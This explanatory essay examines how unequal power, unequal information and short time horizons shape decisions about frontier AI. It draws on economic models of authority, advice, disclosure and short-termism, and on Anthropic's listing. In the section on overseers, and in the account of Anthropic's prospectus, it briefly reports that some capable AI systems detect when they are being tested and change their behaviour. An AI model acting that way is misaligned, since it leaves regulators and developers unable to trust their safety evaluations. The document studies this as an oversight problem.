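# Unequal power, unequal information and short time horizons in decisions about AI

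## The parties, what each knows, and how far ahead each looks

Few people make the decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable systems, called frontier models. The companies' leaders choose what to train, how thoroughly to test it and when to release it. Governments can restrict those choices, and investors can refuse to fund them. Public agencies and universities built the internet's foundations before private firms came in, but in AI the firms came first. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, cites a Stanford count in which industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024.

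Decisions about AI may have effects that last for decades. Most of the people who will live with those effects have little say in the decisions and know less than the people making them. A common claim is that decision-makers therefore give long-term harm too little weight. People who make this claim often mean different things by power, information and short-sightedness, so testing it requires care with these terms. Here, a party is any group with a stake in AI development: company leaders, employees, investors, governments, the public now alive, and future people.

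### Who can decide

Formal authority over a decision is the legal right to make it, while real authority is effective control over it. Real authority often lies with whoever has the information or could make the decision fail. For example, a minister may have the right to ban dangerous models but be unable to tell which ones are dangerous. The engineers who tested the models then hold much of the real authority.

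Anthropic, which listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, is a convenient example because it had to publish its voting rules. Its seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to the Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders have one vote per share but cannot outvote the founders. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) put this less precisely, writing that they would have "zero voice".

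Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares, which carry no votes, as the blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But Anthropic has committed to buying at least $121.3 billion of cloud services from Google and $110 billion from Amazon, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026), and it cannot train or run its models without computing capacity. A supplier in that position may well have real authority over the company even without votes.

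Employees also have some power, since they can object, refuse or quit, but quitting has been expensive. TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026) reports that about 5,100 people, 96% of Anthropic's staff, held shares worth more than $1 million at the listing price. Andrew Benson, whose platform tracks private-company shares, told CNN that few employees had left, because they knew what leaving would cost them.

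| Party | Can decide | Can observe | Stands to gain or lose | Next reckoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | What to train, test and release | Internal tests, incidents, budgets and plans | Wealth, control and reputation; each Anthropic founder sold about $280 million of shares at the listing, by IBTimes UK's count | Next model release; quarterly results or funding round; Anthropic's founders may not sell more shares for up to 365 days |
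| Employees | Little formally; they can object, refuse or quit | Their own team's work, and some of the rest | Pay, shares and professional standing | Dates on which shares vest (become theirs) or become saleable; at Anthropic up to 10% on the first day of trading |
| Large investors | Whether to fund, and sometimes whether to supply computing capacity | Contracts and private briefings | The value of the stake, and sales to the company | Funding round, listing, or the end of a ban on selling |
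| Ordinary shareholders | Whether to buy or sell; a minority of votes at Anthropic | Published filings and the press | The share price | Quarterly results |
| Governments | Laws, liability rules and public purchasing | What companies must or choose to report, and their own tests | Growth, security, votes and blame | Next election: every two years for the US House of Representatives, every four for the president |
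| The public now alive | Votes, purchases and protest | Released products and the press | Jobs, prices, safety and health | No fixed date |
| Future people | Nothing | Nothing | Every effect that lasts | None |

### What each can know

Information asymmetry is a state in which one party knows something relevant to a decision that another party does not. Economists study it in cases where one person, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, as shareholders do with managers and citizens with their representatives. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, sets out the three standard kinds:

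- **Hidden action.** The principal cannot see whether the agent is serving her faithfully. Outsiders cannot watch how much care an AI company takes, for instance, and Anthropic did not state its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.
- **Hidden information.** The principal cannot fully assess the agent's abilities or character beforehand. A government department that buys an AI system is in this position towards the developer.
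- **Non-verifiability.** Both sides may see what happened, yet neither can prove it to a court or a regulator. An employee who watched colleagues rush a safety test may have no record to show for it.

LaCroix points out that, in the idealised economic model, a principal who knows as much as the agent can write a contract that gets him to act as she wants, even when their goals differ. But an agent who shares all her goals may still act against her wishes if the two know different things. Conflict of interest and unequal information are therefore separate conditions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Contracts are also a limited remedy in the case of AI, because most of the public, and all future people, have no contract with the company whose decisions affect them.

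Some relevant facts are unknown to every party, a situation called shared ignorance. Kim argues that even the companies do not fully understand their own systems' capabilities, and find out what a larger model can do by building it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic admitted something similar in its draft prospectus. The company called the possibility that a model knows it is being tested a "significant limitation" on its safety assessments, and warned that some capabilities may become apparent only after release. A rule that forces companies to publish their test results would help with an information asymmetry, but when ignorance is shared, somebody has to do the research before there is anything to disclose.

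### How far ahead each looks

A party's time horizon is how far ahead it counts consequences. The horizon may be short because the party discounts the future, because it expects to leave, or because others judge it at short intervals.

Investors can judge listed companies in the United States at least four times a year, because these companies must file three quarterly reports and an annual one, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). Anthropic's insiders have an added reason to want two of these reports to look good. Another part of the company's shares can be sold after the results for 2026, and the largest part after those for the first quarter of 2027, according to onvista's *Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI is still private, and its investors judge it at funding rounds. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but its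 chief executive, Sam Altman, has signalled that the listing will not go ahead amid growing safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

A reform that lengthens one party's horizon may leave another party knowing less. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed to let companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Supporters, including JPMorgan Chase, argue that quarterly reporting fosters short-termism (McGee, Gillison and Sen, *SEC proposes allowing public companies to opt out of quarterly earnings reports*). Three groups representing investors and their advisers responded that half-yearly filings would widen information gaps (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). The change may also do little to lengthen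 companies' horizons. Britain dropped its quarterly requirement in 2014, but the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026) notes that many British companies still report quarterly because investors want it.

Governments also face short time horizons, because their successors can undo what they do. In its commentary *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expects final SEC rules in early 2027 and doubts that the agency's reforms will outlast the current administration, which has two years left.

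The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a party reduces the weight it gives to later gains and losses. If a harm of size H comes in t years and the party discounts at a rate r, its present value, the weight it carries today, is

PV = H/(1+r)^t

At a discount rate of 3%, a harm of 100 units that comes in 30 years is divided by 1.03 to the power of 30, about 2.43, and counts as 41. At 15%, the divisor is about 66 and the harm counts as 1.5. An executive who will leave in four years and ignores whatever follows counts it as 0, whatever his discount rate. A firm with a discount rate of zero cares about year 30 as much as about tomorrow, but if it bears only 1% of the harm, it counts the harm as 1.

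The manager who counts 1.5 and the firm that counts 1 behave almost identically, since either will go ahead for a small profit, but they need different remedies. Lowering the manager's discount rate to 3% would raise his figure from 1.5 to 41. The firm's low figure doesn't come from impatience, so it will rise only if someone makes the firm pay for more of the harm.

The other 99% of the harm is an external cost, meaning harm that falls on people other than the one who decides. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives a formula for ordinary investment decisions that leaves out such costs. The investor values a project at E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the possible returns spread, and λ is the investor's dislike of risk. E(X) covers the investor's own returns, so it excludes harm to others unless someone deliberately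 adds it. Investors who are more patient or more cautious with their own money still don't count that harm.

Short-termism here means choosing a nearer gain over a later one that is worth more by the decision-maker's own considered standard, or by that of the people it acts for. Everyday usage is looser. The Daily Upside's *SEC Is Revamping Earnings Season. Will Companies Really Ditch Quarterly Reports?* applies the term to companies that focus on near-term goals rather than long-term objectives, which would include a company with a good reason to hurry. A discount rate of 15% does not by itself prove short-termism. An investor who could earn 15% elsewhere at the same risk has reason to discount money at that rate, but a manager who uses it on behalf of owners who would be content with 5% is short-termist.

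### Too little weight, by what standard?

A decision-maker underweights a harm when they give it less weight than they should. How much weight they should give it depends on whose interests count, and there are at least three possible standards. The narrowest counts only the decision-maker's own long-run interests, a wider one counts the interests of everyone alive, and the widest also counts those of future people.

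Whether the patient firm in the example counts the harm correctly depends on whose interests set the standard. Suppose that 60 of the harm of 100 will fall on people now living, including the firm's owners, and 40 on people not yet born. If the standard is the firm's own long-run interest, it is right to count only 1, because that is all it will lose. It should count 60 if the standard is the interests of everyone alive, and 100 if future people are included. The executive who leaves in four years may misjudge even his own long-run interest, if he will still own shares in year 30 or have to live with the effects of his decision.

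These figures assume no discounting. A 3% discount rate reduces the figure for the widest standard from 100 to 41. Ethicists and economists have long disagreed about whether it is right to discount harm to people merely because they live later.

The law can also partly determine whose interests a particular company must consider. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. The Financial Express quotes the company's aim of balancing both with the interests of those its conduct materially affects. The directors' duty requires them to consider more than profit, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each interest.

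### The claim and its rivals

With these terms the common claim has four steps:

1. Say over AI development is unequal.
2. Information about it is unequal.
3. Those who have both the say and the information receive their rewards soon.
4. So long-term harms get too little weight.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises by logic alone. Unequal say can lengthen time horizons, because founders who cannot lose a shareholder vote can ignore a bad quarter. The word "soon" also needs qualifying. Each Anthropic founder made about $280 million from the sale at the listing, which is a large near-term reward but only roughly 1.4% of the holdings that the Financial Express lists for each. The value of the rest depends on the later share price. According to onvista, the shares trade at 226 times yearly earnings, which makes sense only for buyers who expect most of the profit to come years from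 now.

Three other explanations would produce the same neglect without any short-sightedness.

*External cost.* The decision-maker looks far ahead, sees the harm and knows that others will bear it. If this is right, companies should look after their own long-term interests but neglect other people's interests, even those only a month away. They should neglect them less when a liability rule makes the company pay for the harm, even if nobody's time horizon changes. Anthropic's contracts fit the prediction about a company's own interests. By IBTimes UK's figures, about half of its $900.9 billion in commitments, mostly for computing, falls due after 2030, so the company can evidently plan beyond the next earnings report. But long contracts don't show how it treats harm to others, and a company afraid of losing out to rivals might sign them too.

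A race is a contest in which being first brings an advantage and care slows a competitor down. Every company in a race may prefer that all of them slow down, but still lose by slowing down alone. If a company believes that rivals would cause nine-tenths of the harm anyway, its own restraint prevents only 10 of the 100, before any discounting. Racing would be a more likely explanation if companies became more cautious as their lead grew and less cautious when a rival caught up, or if they slowed down once a binding agreement covered everyone. Anthropic's statements are consistent with this explanation. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic told investors it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model releases to stay competitive. thezvi takes the later filing to mean that Anthropic will not undertake pacing alone, where pacing means deliberately slowing the development of AI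 capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Such statements are weak evidence, because a company that did not want to slow down at all would have good reason to say the same.

*Honest disagreement about risk.* A decision-maker may give the harm its full weight but think it unlikely. With equal patience and equal concern for others, someone who puts the probability of a harm of 100 at 2% counts it as 2, and someone who puts it at 50% counts it as 50. If this explains the disagreement, experts with no money at stake should disagree about as widely as the companies and their critics do, and people should change course when new evidence changes their minds. If opinions follow shareholdings instead, the disagreement looks less honest. Decision-makers may also simply be wrong. Tomei and colleagues argue that in a boom firms may underestimate how widely the returns on AI investments can vary.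 Longer contracts for executives would not correct that kind of mistake, which calls for better estimates.

Unlike the other three explanations, short-termism predicts that caution will fall before an earnings report, a vesting date or an election and recover afterwards, even if rivals, liability and beliefs about risk stay the same. It also predicts that leaders near the end of their tenure will take less care over distant harm than leaders who expect to stay.

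All four factors may operate at once, and their effects multiply. A firm might discount at 3%, bear 1% of the harm, think that its restraint would prevent a tenth of it, and put the probability of the harm at one half. It would then count a harm of 100 as 100 × 0.41 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.02. An observer who sees only that the firm took no precaution cannot tell which factor reduced the number most. That requires cases in which only one factor changes.

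## Models of who knows and who decides

With a formal model, a researcher can change one factor and hold the rest fixed. Economists' models of authority and advice mostly leave out patience, so the parties differ only in what they know and what they want. If an overseer in such a model still allows harm, a short time horizon cannot be the cause.

### How an overseer ends up approving

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a principal who has formal authority to choose a project and an agent who investigates the options for her. She could be a company's board and he its chief executive, or she could be a regulator and he a developer. All the projects look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one is so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The decision goes as follows:

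1. Both investigate. The principal learns what every project would bring with probability E, and the agent with probability e. More effort raises these probabilities but costs more.
2. An agent who has learned something proposes his favourite project. An agent who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing.
3. A principal who has learned something picks her own favourite, whatever he proposed. If she has learned nothing, she approves his proposal.

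She approves it because his favourite will on average bring her something, while rejecting it brings nothing. Before the cost of investigating, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

where B is what her own favourite project is worth to her, and α is the share of B that she can expect from his. The closer their interests, the higher α is.

Suppose a principal learns enough to act with probability 0.2 and her agent does with probability 0.9. She then makes her own choice 20% of the time and approves his proposal 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8% of cases, neither knows enough to act. If she takes on more agents and her probability falls to 0.05, she approves his proposals 85.5% of the time. Her legal rights haven't changed, but he has most of the real authority. Information is only one source of such authority. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, then reinstated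 him after most of the staff threatened to leave.

Urgency has an effect similar to overload. Aghion and Tirole give the example of a product that earns money only until a better one replaces it. Every month of checking costs the principal a month of earnings, so the shorter the product's life, the sooner she gives up checking and approves it. Even a perfectly patient principal would do this. AI companies often replace their models within months, so a board that shares in the profits has a reason to check hastily. A safety regulator has less reason to hurry, because it doesn't lose the earnings.

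The agent may also prefer to keep the principal ignorant. Briefing her makes her more likely to choose for herself, so he gains from it only if her choice would suit him well enough. If her favourite project would give him 30% of what his own would, and he has a 90% chance of finding his own, he does better to say nothing. In the basic model, an agent who has the final say always benefits when she knows more, because she cannot overrule him. Giving a regulator the power to overrule AI companies may therefore lead them to volunteer less information, unless the law also requires them to report.

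More checking by the principal can also leave her with fewer good proposals, because an agent who expects to be overruled puts less effort into investigating. Aghion and Tirole add that checking does improve behaviour when everybody knows beforehand what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement. This applies to some of a safety regulator's work, such as checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, but not to judging which of several designs is safest.

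The principal's weakness in the model depends on the assumption that the agent's favourite project never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole drop this assumption in a footnote. If one project would harm her and the agent can prove which one it is, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled that project out. A dangerous AI system is such a project for a safety regulator, so a regulator that knows very little can have real authority if the law puts the burden of proof on the developer. If companies don't need a licence, they can release a system unless the regulator objects, and a regulator that knows very little has no grounds to object.

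### Advice that nobody can check

Developers cannot prove everything they know. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows the truth, wants a somewhat different decision from the person he advises, and can say anything without penalty. In the model, the adviser in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth.

Suppose the risk of a new AI system is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants the strictness of its rules to equal the risk. Only the developer knows the risk, and it wants strictness to be 0.1 lower. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from its own ideal. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer facing a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5. The regulator would expect this and add 0.1, the developer would then subtract 0.2, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the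 figures.

The words "low" and "high" can still carry some information. Call the dividing line between them c. A regulator that hears "low" sets strictness at the middle of the lower interval, c/2, and one that hears "high" sets it at (1 + c)/2. A developer whose risk is exactly c must find the two equally attractive, or it would shift the line. Its ideal is c − 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between them:

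c − 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = 0.7

The regulator sets strictness at 0.35 when the developer reports low risk and at 0.85 when it reports high risk. A developer with a risk of 0.8 wants strictness of 0.7 and would find 0.35 too lax, so it admits that its risk is high.

A third message is impossible here. By the same reasoning, each interval must be longer than the one above it by four times the gap between the two sides' ideals, or 0.4 here. Three intervals would therefore need a total length of more than 1.2, but the whole range has length 1. The dividing line between two messages lies at 0.5 plus twice the gap, so it reaches 1 when the gap is 0.25. From then on, the developer would say "low" whatever the risk, and the regulator would learn nothing.

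The gap may come from an external cost, a higher discount rate or fear of rivals. The regulator hears the same vague advice in each case, so the vagueness is not evidence of short-termism.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, argues that the regulator should let the developer decide, provided that their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the regulator's uncertainty. In the example, a developer that decides for itself always makes the rules too lax by 0.1, which gives an average squared error of 0.01. The average is 0.031 if the regulator decides after hearing the developer's advice, and 0.083 if it decides without any. The table shows other gaps and allows strictness below zero, which would amount to a subsidy.

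| Gap between the two ideals | Credible messages | Average squared error if the regulator decides on advice | Average squared error if the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | none | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.35 | none | 0.083 | 0.123 |

Once the gap between the strictness the regulator prefers and the strictness the developer prefers exceeds about 0.29, the regulator does best to ignore the developer and set strictness at 0.5. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal, here the regulator, worse off unless the conflict is extreme. These results support letting AI companies regulate themselves only when the gap is small. A developer that would bear 1% of the harm may want far laxer rules than the people who would bear the rest.

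Dessein also assumes that the agent already has the information. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses what to learn. If he will make the decision himself, he learns what is best for him. If he has to persuade a decision-maker, he knows that she will discount self-serving advice, and under some conditions he gathers information that is equally useful to both of them. She is then better off keeping the decision than delegating it to him. By this logic, an AI developer that can decide alone might study which safeguards annoy its customers, while one that has to convince a regulator also has a reason to study harm to bystanders.

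A regulator can also listen to several advisers. In *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001), two fully informed experts advise a decision-maker in turn. The second expert helps only if the two are biased in opposite directions, and even then the decision-maker doesn't get the whole truth. So a second AI company that wants lax rules is a poor substitute for a critic who wants strict ones. But the model assumes that the critic knows as much as the company, and most outside critics cannot see a company's internal tests.

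A go-between may help for a similar reason. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who hears a junior official's report through a senior official with the opposite bias. For some degrees of conflict, the minister then does better by keeping the decision than by handing it over, contrary to Dessein's result.

### Evidence that anybody can check

Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) assumed instead that a party can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* calls this verifiable disclosure. For example, suppose outsiders know that every developer has tested its system and got a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. If no developer publishes its score, outsiders assume that each has the average, 50. Every developer with a higher score then gains by publishing it. Outsiders now assume that the silent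 developers average 25, so those with scores above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, requires no disclosure law and continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has no reason to publish.

Unravelling happens only if outsiders pay attention and treat silence as bad news. Publishing must also have few downsides, but a detailed safety report can help rivals or people who want to misuse the system. The model implies that AI companies would disclose everything, but they have not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry.

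Unravelling may also stop early because outsiders may not know whether a firm has any evidence (Dye, 1985). Suppose that only 50 of 100 developers have test results, and outsiders can't tell which. The 29 with scores above about 41 publish. The other 21 stay silent, and outsiders can't distinguish them from the 50 without results. The average score of all 71 silent developers is about 41, so outsiders assume a score of 41 for each, and a developer that scored 35 gains 6 points by not publishing.

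If 90 of the 100 have results, the line falls from 41 to 24, because a silent company is now more likely to be hiding a bad result. A rule that made public only whether a company had tested its system would therefore pressure the company to publish its results too.

Dye's argument can also give developers a reason not to test, but only if bad results are hard to hide. When hiding them is easy, a developer gains by testing, because it can publish a good score and hide a bad one. In the example with 50 tested developers, secretly running the test is worth about 17 points on average. But a bad result may come out anyway, through a lawsuit, a leak or a legal duty to publish. A developer that suspects a low score then does better not to test, and can truthfully say that it has no evidence of danger. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which Bommasani and colleagues favour, makes hidden results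 more likely to come out and so strengthens the reason not to test. A duty to publish results should therefore come with a duty to test.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues also propose a reward for disclosure. Only developers that report safety information would receive what other developers report.

A developer that honestly believes its system is safe has a reason to want a test. People who reason correctly expect new evidence, on average, to leave their own beliefs unchanged. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* starts from this basic property of probability. A developer that expects a score of 80 while outsiders expect 50 should therefore expect a credible test to bring the outsiders closer to its own view. If it refuses a test that is inexpensive and reveals no secrets, honest disagreement becomes a less likely explanation for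 the refusal.

### Concentrated gains and thin losses

Disclosure helps only people who can act on what they learn. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to pursue an interest all their members share. Each member benefits from the result whether or not they helped, so each prefers to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member's share of the gain may be large enough to make doing all the work worthwhile.

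Suppose that a safety rule would cost five AI companies $2 billion each and prevent $100 of harm to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $30 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion. A company that can cut the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points expects to gain $100 million, enough to hire many lobbyists. A citizen who raises that chance by one in a million expects to gain a hundredth of a cent.

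Discounting for delay makes little difference to this result. If the harm is 30 years away, a discount rate of 3% cuts the citizen's stake from $100 to $41, but the citizen already had no reason to act over $100, so the companies would out-organise even a public that did not discount the future. The larger effect of delay is that some of the people who will suffer the harm are not yet born and cannot organise.

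George Stigler applied similar reasoning to government in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries tend to get the regulation they want, because they can offer politicians votes and money, while learning about each rule takes most voters too much time and effort. By this reasoning, a large AI company may welcome strict rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

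Aghion and Tirole find free riding among overseers too. If ten equal co-owners supervise one manager, each gets a tenth of the benefit of checking him, and they check less in total than a single owner would if checking gets only slightly harder as each person does more. But when a little checking is easy and a lot is very hard, ten owners who each do a little may learn more than one who does it all. A large public is therefore not necessarily a weak overseer if each person's part is small and easy.

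Olson's argument also makes most environmental and consumer laws hard to explain, since they benefit large groups at the expense of small ones. Politicians, campaigners and journalists can gain votes, donations or readers by taking up a scattered group's cause. Some opponents of AI companies are also small groups with a lot to lose, such as insurers who would have to pay for accidents. Unequal stakes give the companies an advantage but don't guarantee that they will win.

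### A developer that does not understand its own system

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent either learns everything about the projects or knows that he has learned nothing. AI developers are often somewhere in between. Their tests may miss a capability that appears only after release, as Anthropic has warned its investors, so a developer that publishes every result may still give the regulator a false picture. Undiscovered capabilities also change the incentives in a race, but a developer with no rivals would still face the problem of tests that miss them.

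In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an agent's ignorance does no harm, because an agent who knows he has learned nothing recommends doing nothing, since a bad choice would hurt him too. Aghion and Tirole also consider a project that the agent knows, without investigating, will benefit him and harm the principal. Releasing an untested AI system could be such a project if the revenue comes at once and the harm falls on others. An agent with this option may investigate less when he has the final say, whereas in the basic model having the final say makes him investigate more. He neglects to investigate because the harm falls on others, so a developer that would bear all the harm itself would have reason to wait, however little it knew.

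Aghion and Tirole propose forbidding the harmful project in advance if both sides know its effects, and otherwise letting the principal veto it once its effects become known. A ban on releasing untested systems would be an example of the first remedy. A later veto works if the developer can withdraw the product, but it may come too late if the developer has published the system for anyone to copy.

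### An overseer that cannot evaluate what it sees

Even complete access to an AI system may not tell an overseer what it needs to know. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six oversight arrangements, from the control of sentencing software in American state courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque because its maker keeps the method secret. It predicts no better than untrained volunteers, and anyone with statistical training could assess it if the maker had to disclose how it works. Disclosure helps much less with the most capable AI systems, because some of them can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost argues that this problem remains even when an overseer has full access to a system's internal parameters and training records. An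 overseer that uses AI to check these systems may have to rely on the same kind of system it cannot evaluate.

This objection is serious for the models of disclosure, because unravelling works only if outsiders can verify what a company shows them. A regulator that cannot interpret a test result has to treat it as just another claim, which leaves it with the vague advice of Crawford and Sobel's model. Placing the burden of proof on the developer also achieves less, because the regulator can't tell whether the developer has met it. The regulator could still refuse every application, but the public would then lose the benefits of safe systems.

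Rost's comparison is weak evidence that this is already happening. Rost alone gave all 36 ratings, six for each arrangement. The most capable systems in the sample also come under some of the weakest rules, and Rost acknowledges that six cases can't show whether capability or weak rules cause the trouble. The US Food and Drug Administration does well in the comparison. It has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and its reviewers can still assess how most of them perform, although none of the devices uses generative AI. An overseer may also be able to stop a system without understanding its reasoning. In Rost's ratings, good institutional design matters more for correcting or halting a system than for justifying decisions to the public.

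Independent testers could supply the skill that a regulator lacks. Bommasani and colleagues recommend outside evaluations, with legal protection for the people who do them. But they say AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science, so even a skilled tester may be unable to settle the question. Kolt and colleagues think government bodies that receive safety reports need technical competence, secure storage, the authority to act and independence. Regulators have lacked some of these in the past. Kolt and colleagues cite early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which left out general-purpose models altogether, as a case of regulators being caught off guard.

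Testers need independence as much as regulators do. A tester that relies on the developer for fees, or for access to its next system, has a reason to describe risks as the developer would. The regulator should then discount the tester's reports as it would the developer's own. The tester has less reason to please the developer if the regulator chooses and pays it, and if the law guarantees it access regardless of what it finds.

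## Models of short and conflicting time horizons

Unlike the models of authority and advice, some models account for patience. They show that managers, governments and groups can give up a larger gain later for a smaller one now, even when everyone involved reasons correctly.

### A manager who borrows from next year

In the 1980s many economists doubted that the stock market could make managers short-termist. If inflated profits don't fool investors, they argued, managers have no reason to inflate them. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may do so anyway. His model works as follows:

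1. A company's profit is partly lasting and partly luck. Investors can't separate the two, so they use this year's profit to help forecast later years.
2. The manager can secretly raise this year's profit at the expense of next year's, for example by cutting customer service. Stein calls this borrowing. It costs more than the investors' discount rate, and each further dollar costs more than the last.
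3. The manager cares about long-run profit, but also about today's share price, because he or the owners he works for will soon sell some shares.
4. Investors know all this, so they work out how much he will borrow and correct for it.

Suppose a company would earn $100 million a year without any borrowing from future profit, and pays out all its profit. Every year, its manager borrows $10 million from the next year's profit, which reduces that profit by $13 million. The company therefore reports $97 million a year (100 + 10 − 13). Investors know about the borrowing and correctly conclude that the underlying profit is $100 million, but the owners still lose $3 million a year.

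If the manager stops, the company reports $87 million, because it still has to make up for last year's borrowing. Investors can't see that he has stopped, so they add their usual $3 million and conclude that the underlying profit has fallen to $90 million. If each dollar of this apparent fall lowers their forecast for every later year by 30 cents, and they discount at 10%, the company's value falls by $30 million.

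If the manager stops, owners who are about to sell a twelfth of their shares lose $10 million of this year's profit and another $2.5 million on the sale. They gain eleven-twelfths of the $13 million saved next year, which is worth $10.8 million today. Stopping would leave them $1.7 million worse off, so the manager carries on. If they meant to keep all their shares, stopping would make them $1.8 million better off.

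In general, the manager borrows until the last dollar costs

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

dollars next year, where r is the discount rate, π is the fraction of shares to be sold, and α is the change in the profit forecast for each dollar of this year's profit. Here the result is 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. The manager turns down any hidden investment that returns less than 50%, though long-term owners would want everything above 10%. He is short-termist by their standard. If π is zero, he doesn't borrow at all.

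The result depends on outsiders not seeing the borrowing. Investors can see a new factory, but they can't easily tell whether weak profits come from extra spending on customers or from bad management. Investors in an AI company can likewise see its data centres, but an extra month of safety testing may look to them like an ordinary delay. Stein points out that short-termism may not show up in ordinary accounting data, because managers are least likely to cut the investments that appear clearly in the accounts.

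The manager must also care about the current share price. He may care because a bidder could take over the company, his pay depends on the price, or the company will need to issue new shares. Anthropic's founders can't lose a shareholder vote, which protects them from hostile bidders but not from the need to raise money. A private company that depends on frequent funding rounds is under similar pressure.

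Current profit must also help investors predict future profit. Stein notes that it helps little with a start-up whose main product doesn't exist yet. If α is zero in the example, the return that the manager demands falls from 50% to 20%. It stays above 10% because the people who buy the shares still bear part of the hidden cost. Anthropic's share price suggests that its investors also look well beyond this year's profit. But they have to judge the company by something, perhaps its revenue growth or latest model, and managers can also make those look better at the expense of future profit.

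The economist Michael Jensen, whom Stein was answering, thought stock market pressure was useful because it stops managers from wasting money. He cited evidence that share prices usually rise when companies announce new investments. Stein replied that this doesn't show that managers invest enough. Investors would also welcome the announcements of a manager who accepted only projects that return 50% and turned down other worthwhile ones. Pressure may well cut both waste and worthwhile investment, and the model doesn't determine which effect is larger. The model also leaves out external costs, which even a more patient manager could ignore.

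### A government that may lose office

Elections can shorten a government's horizon even if its members are perfectly patient. *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1990) models political parties that want different things and alternate in office. Each party uses government debt to influence what its successor can do.

A simplified version with two years shows how the chance of re-election matters. A government collects 100 in taxes each year and can borrow an amount b in the first year, without interest, to repay in the second. It values only its own programmes, and its rival would spend the money on different ones. If its chance of re-election is p, it chooses b to maximise

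u(100 + b) + p × u(100 − b)

where u is the benefit of spending on its programmes. If u is a logarithm, so that each further unit of spending adds less benefit, the best choice is b = 100 × (1 − p)/(1 + p). A government that is certain to stay borrows nothing. With an even chance of losing, it borrows 33, spends 133 and leaves 67 for the second year. If its chance of re-election is only 25%, it spends 160 and leaves 40.

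The chance of re-election acts as a discount factor in the formula, so a government with an even chance of losing behaves as if it had a discount rate of 100%. If each party expects to govern half the time, both would do better under a rule against borrowing, but whichever is in office gains by breaking it.

How much the government borrows also depends on how much the parties disagree. Suppose the government gets half as much benefit from its rival's spending as from its own. With an even chance of losing, it then borrows 14 instead of 33. If it values the rival's programmes as much as its own, it borrows nothing, however likely it is to lose.

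The model predicts that governments will neglect some delayed costs of AI more than others. If weak rules today mean that a later government must pay to retrain displaced workers, the money will partly come from programmes that today's government doesn't care about. A catastrophe would hurt both parties' supporters, so today's government would count that cost in full, even if it expected to be out of office by then. The model assumes that politicians care about outcomes; a politician who cared only about holding office would ignore both costs. A government that expects to lose may regulate more if it can pass rules that a laxer successor would find hard to repeal.

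### A group that reverses its own plans

Boards, coalitions and legislatures include people with different discount rates. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, found that this difference alone can make a group abandon its plans, even if none of its members would abandon their own.

In a simple example, two directors have equal say. The impatient director has a yearly discount factor of 0.5, so a gain of 1 next year is worth 0.5 to him now. The patient director's factor is 0.9. These factors correspond to discount rates of 100% and about 11%. The directors choose the option with the higher value when their two valuations are averaged.

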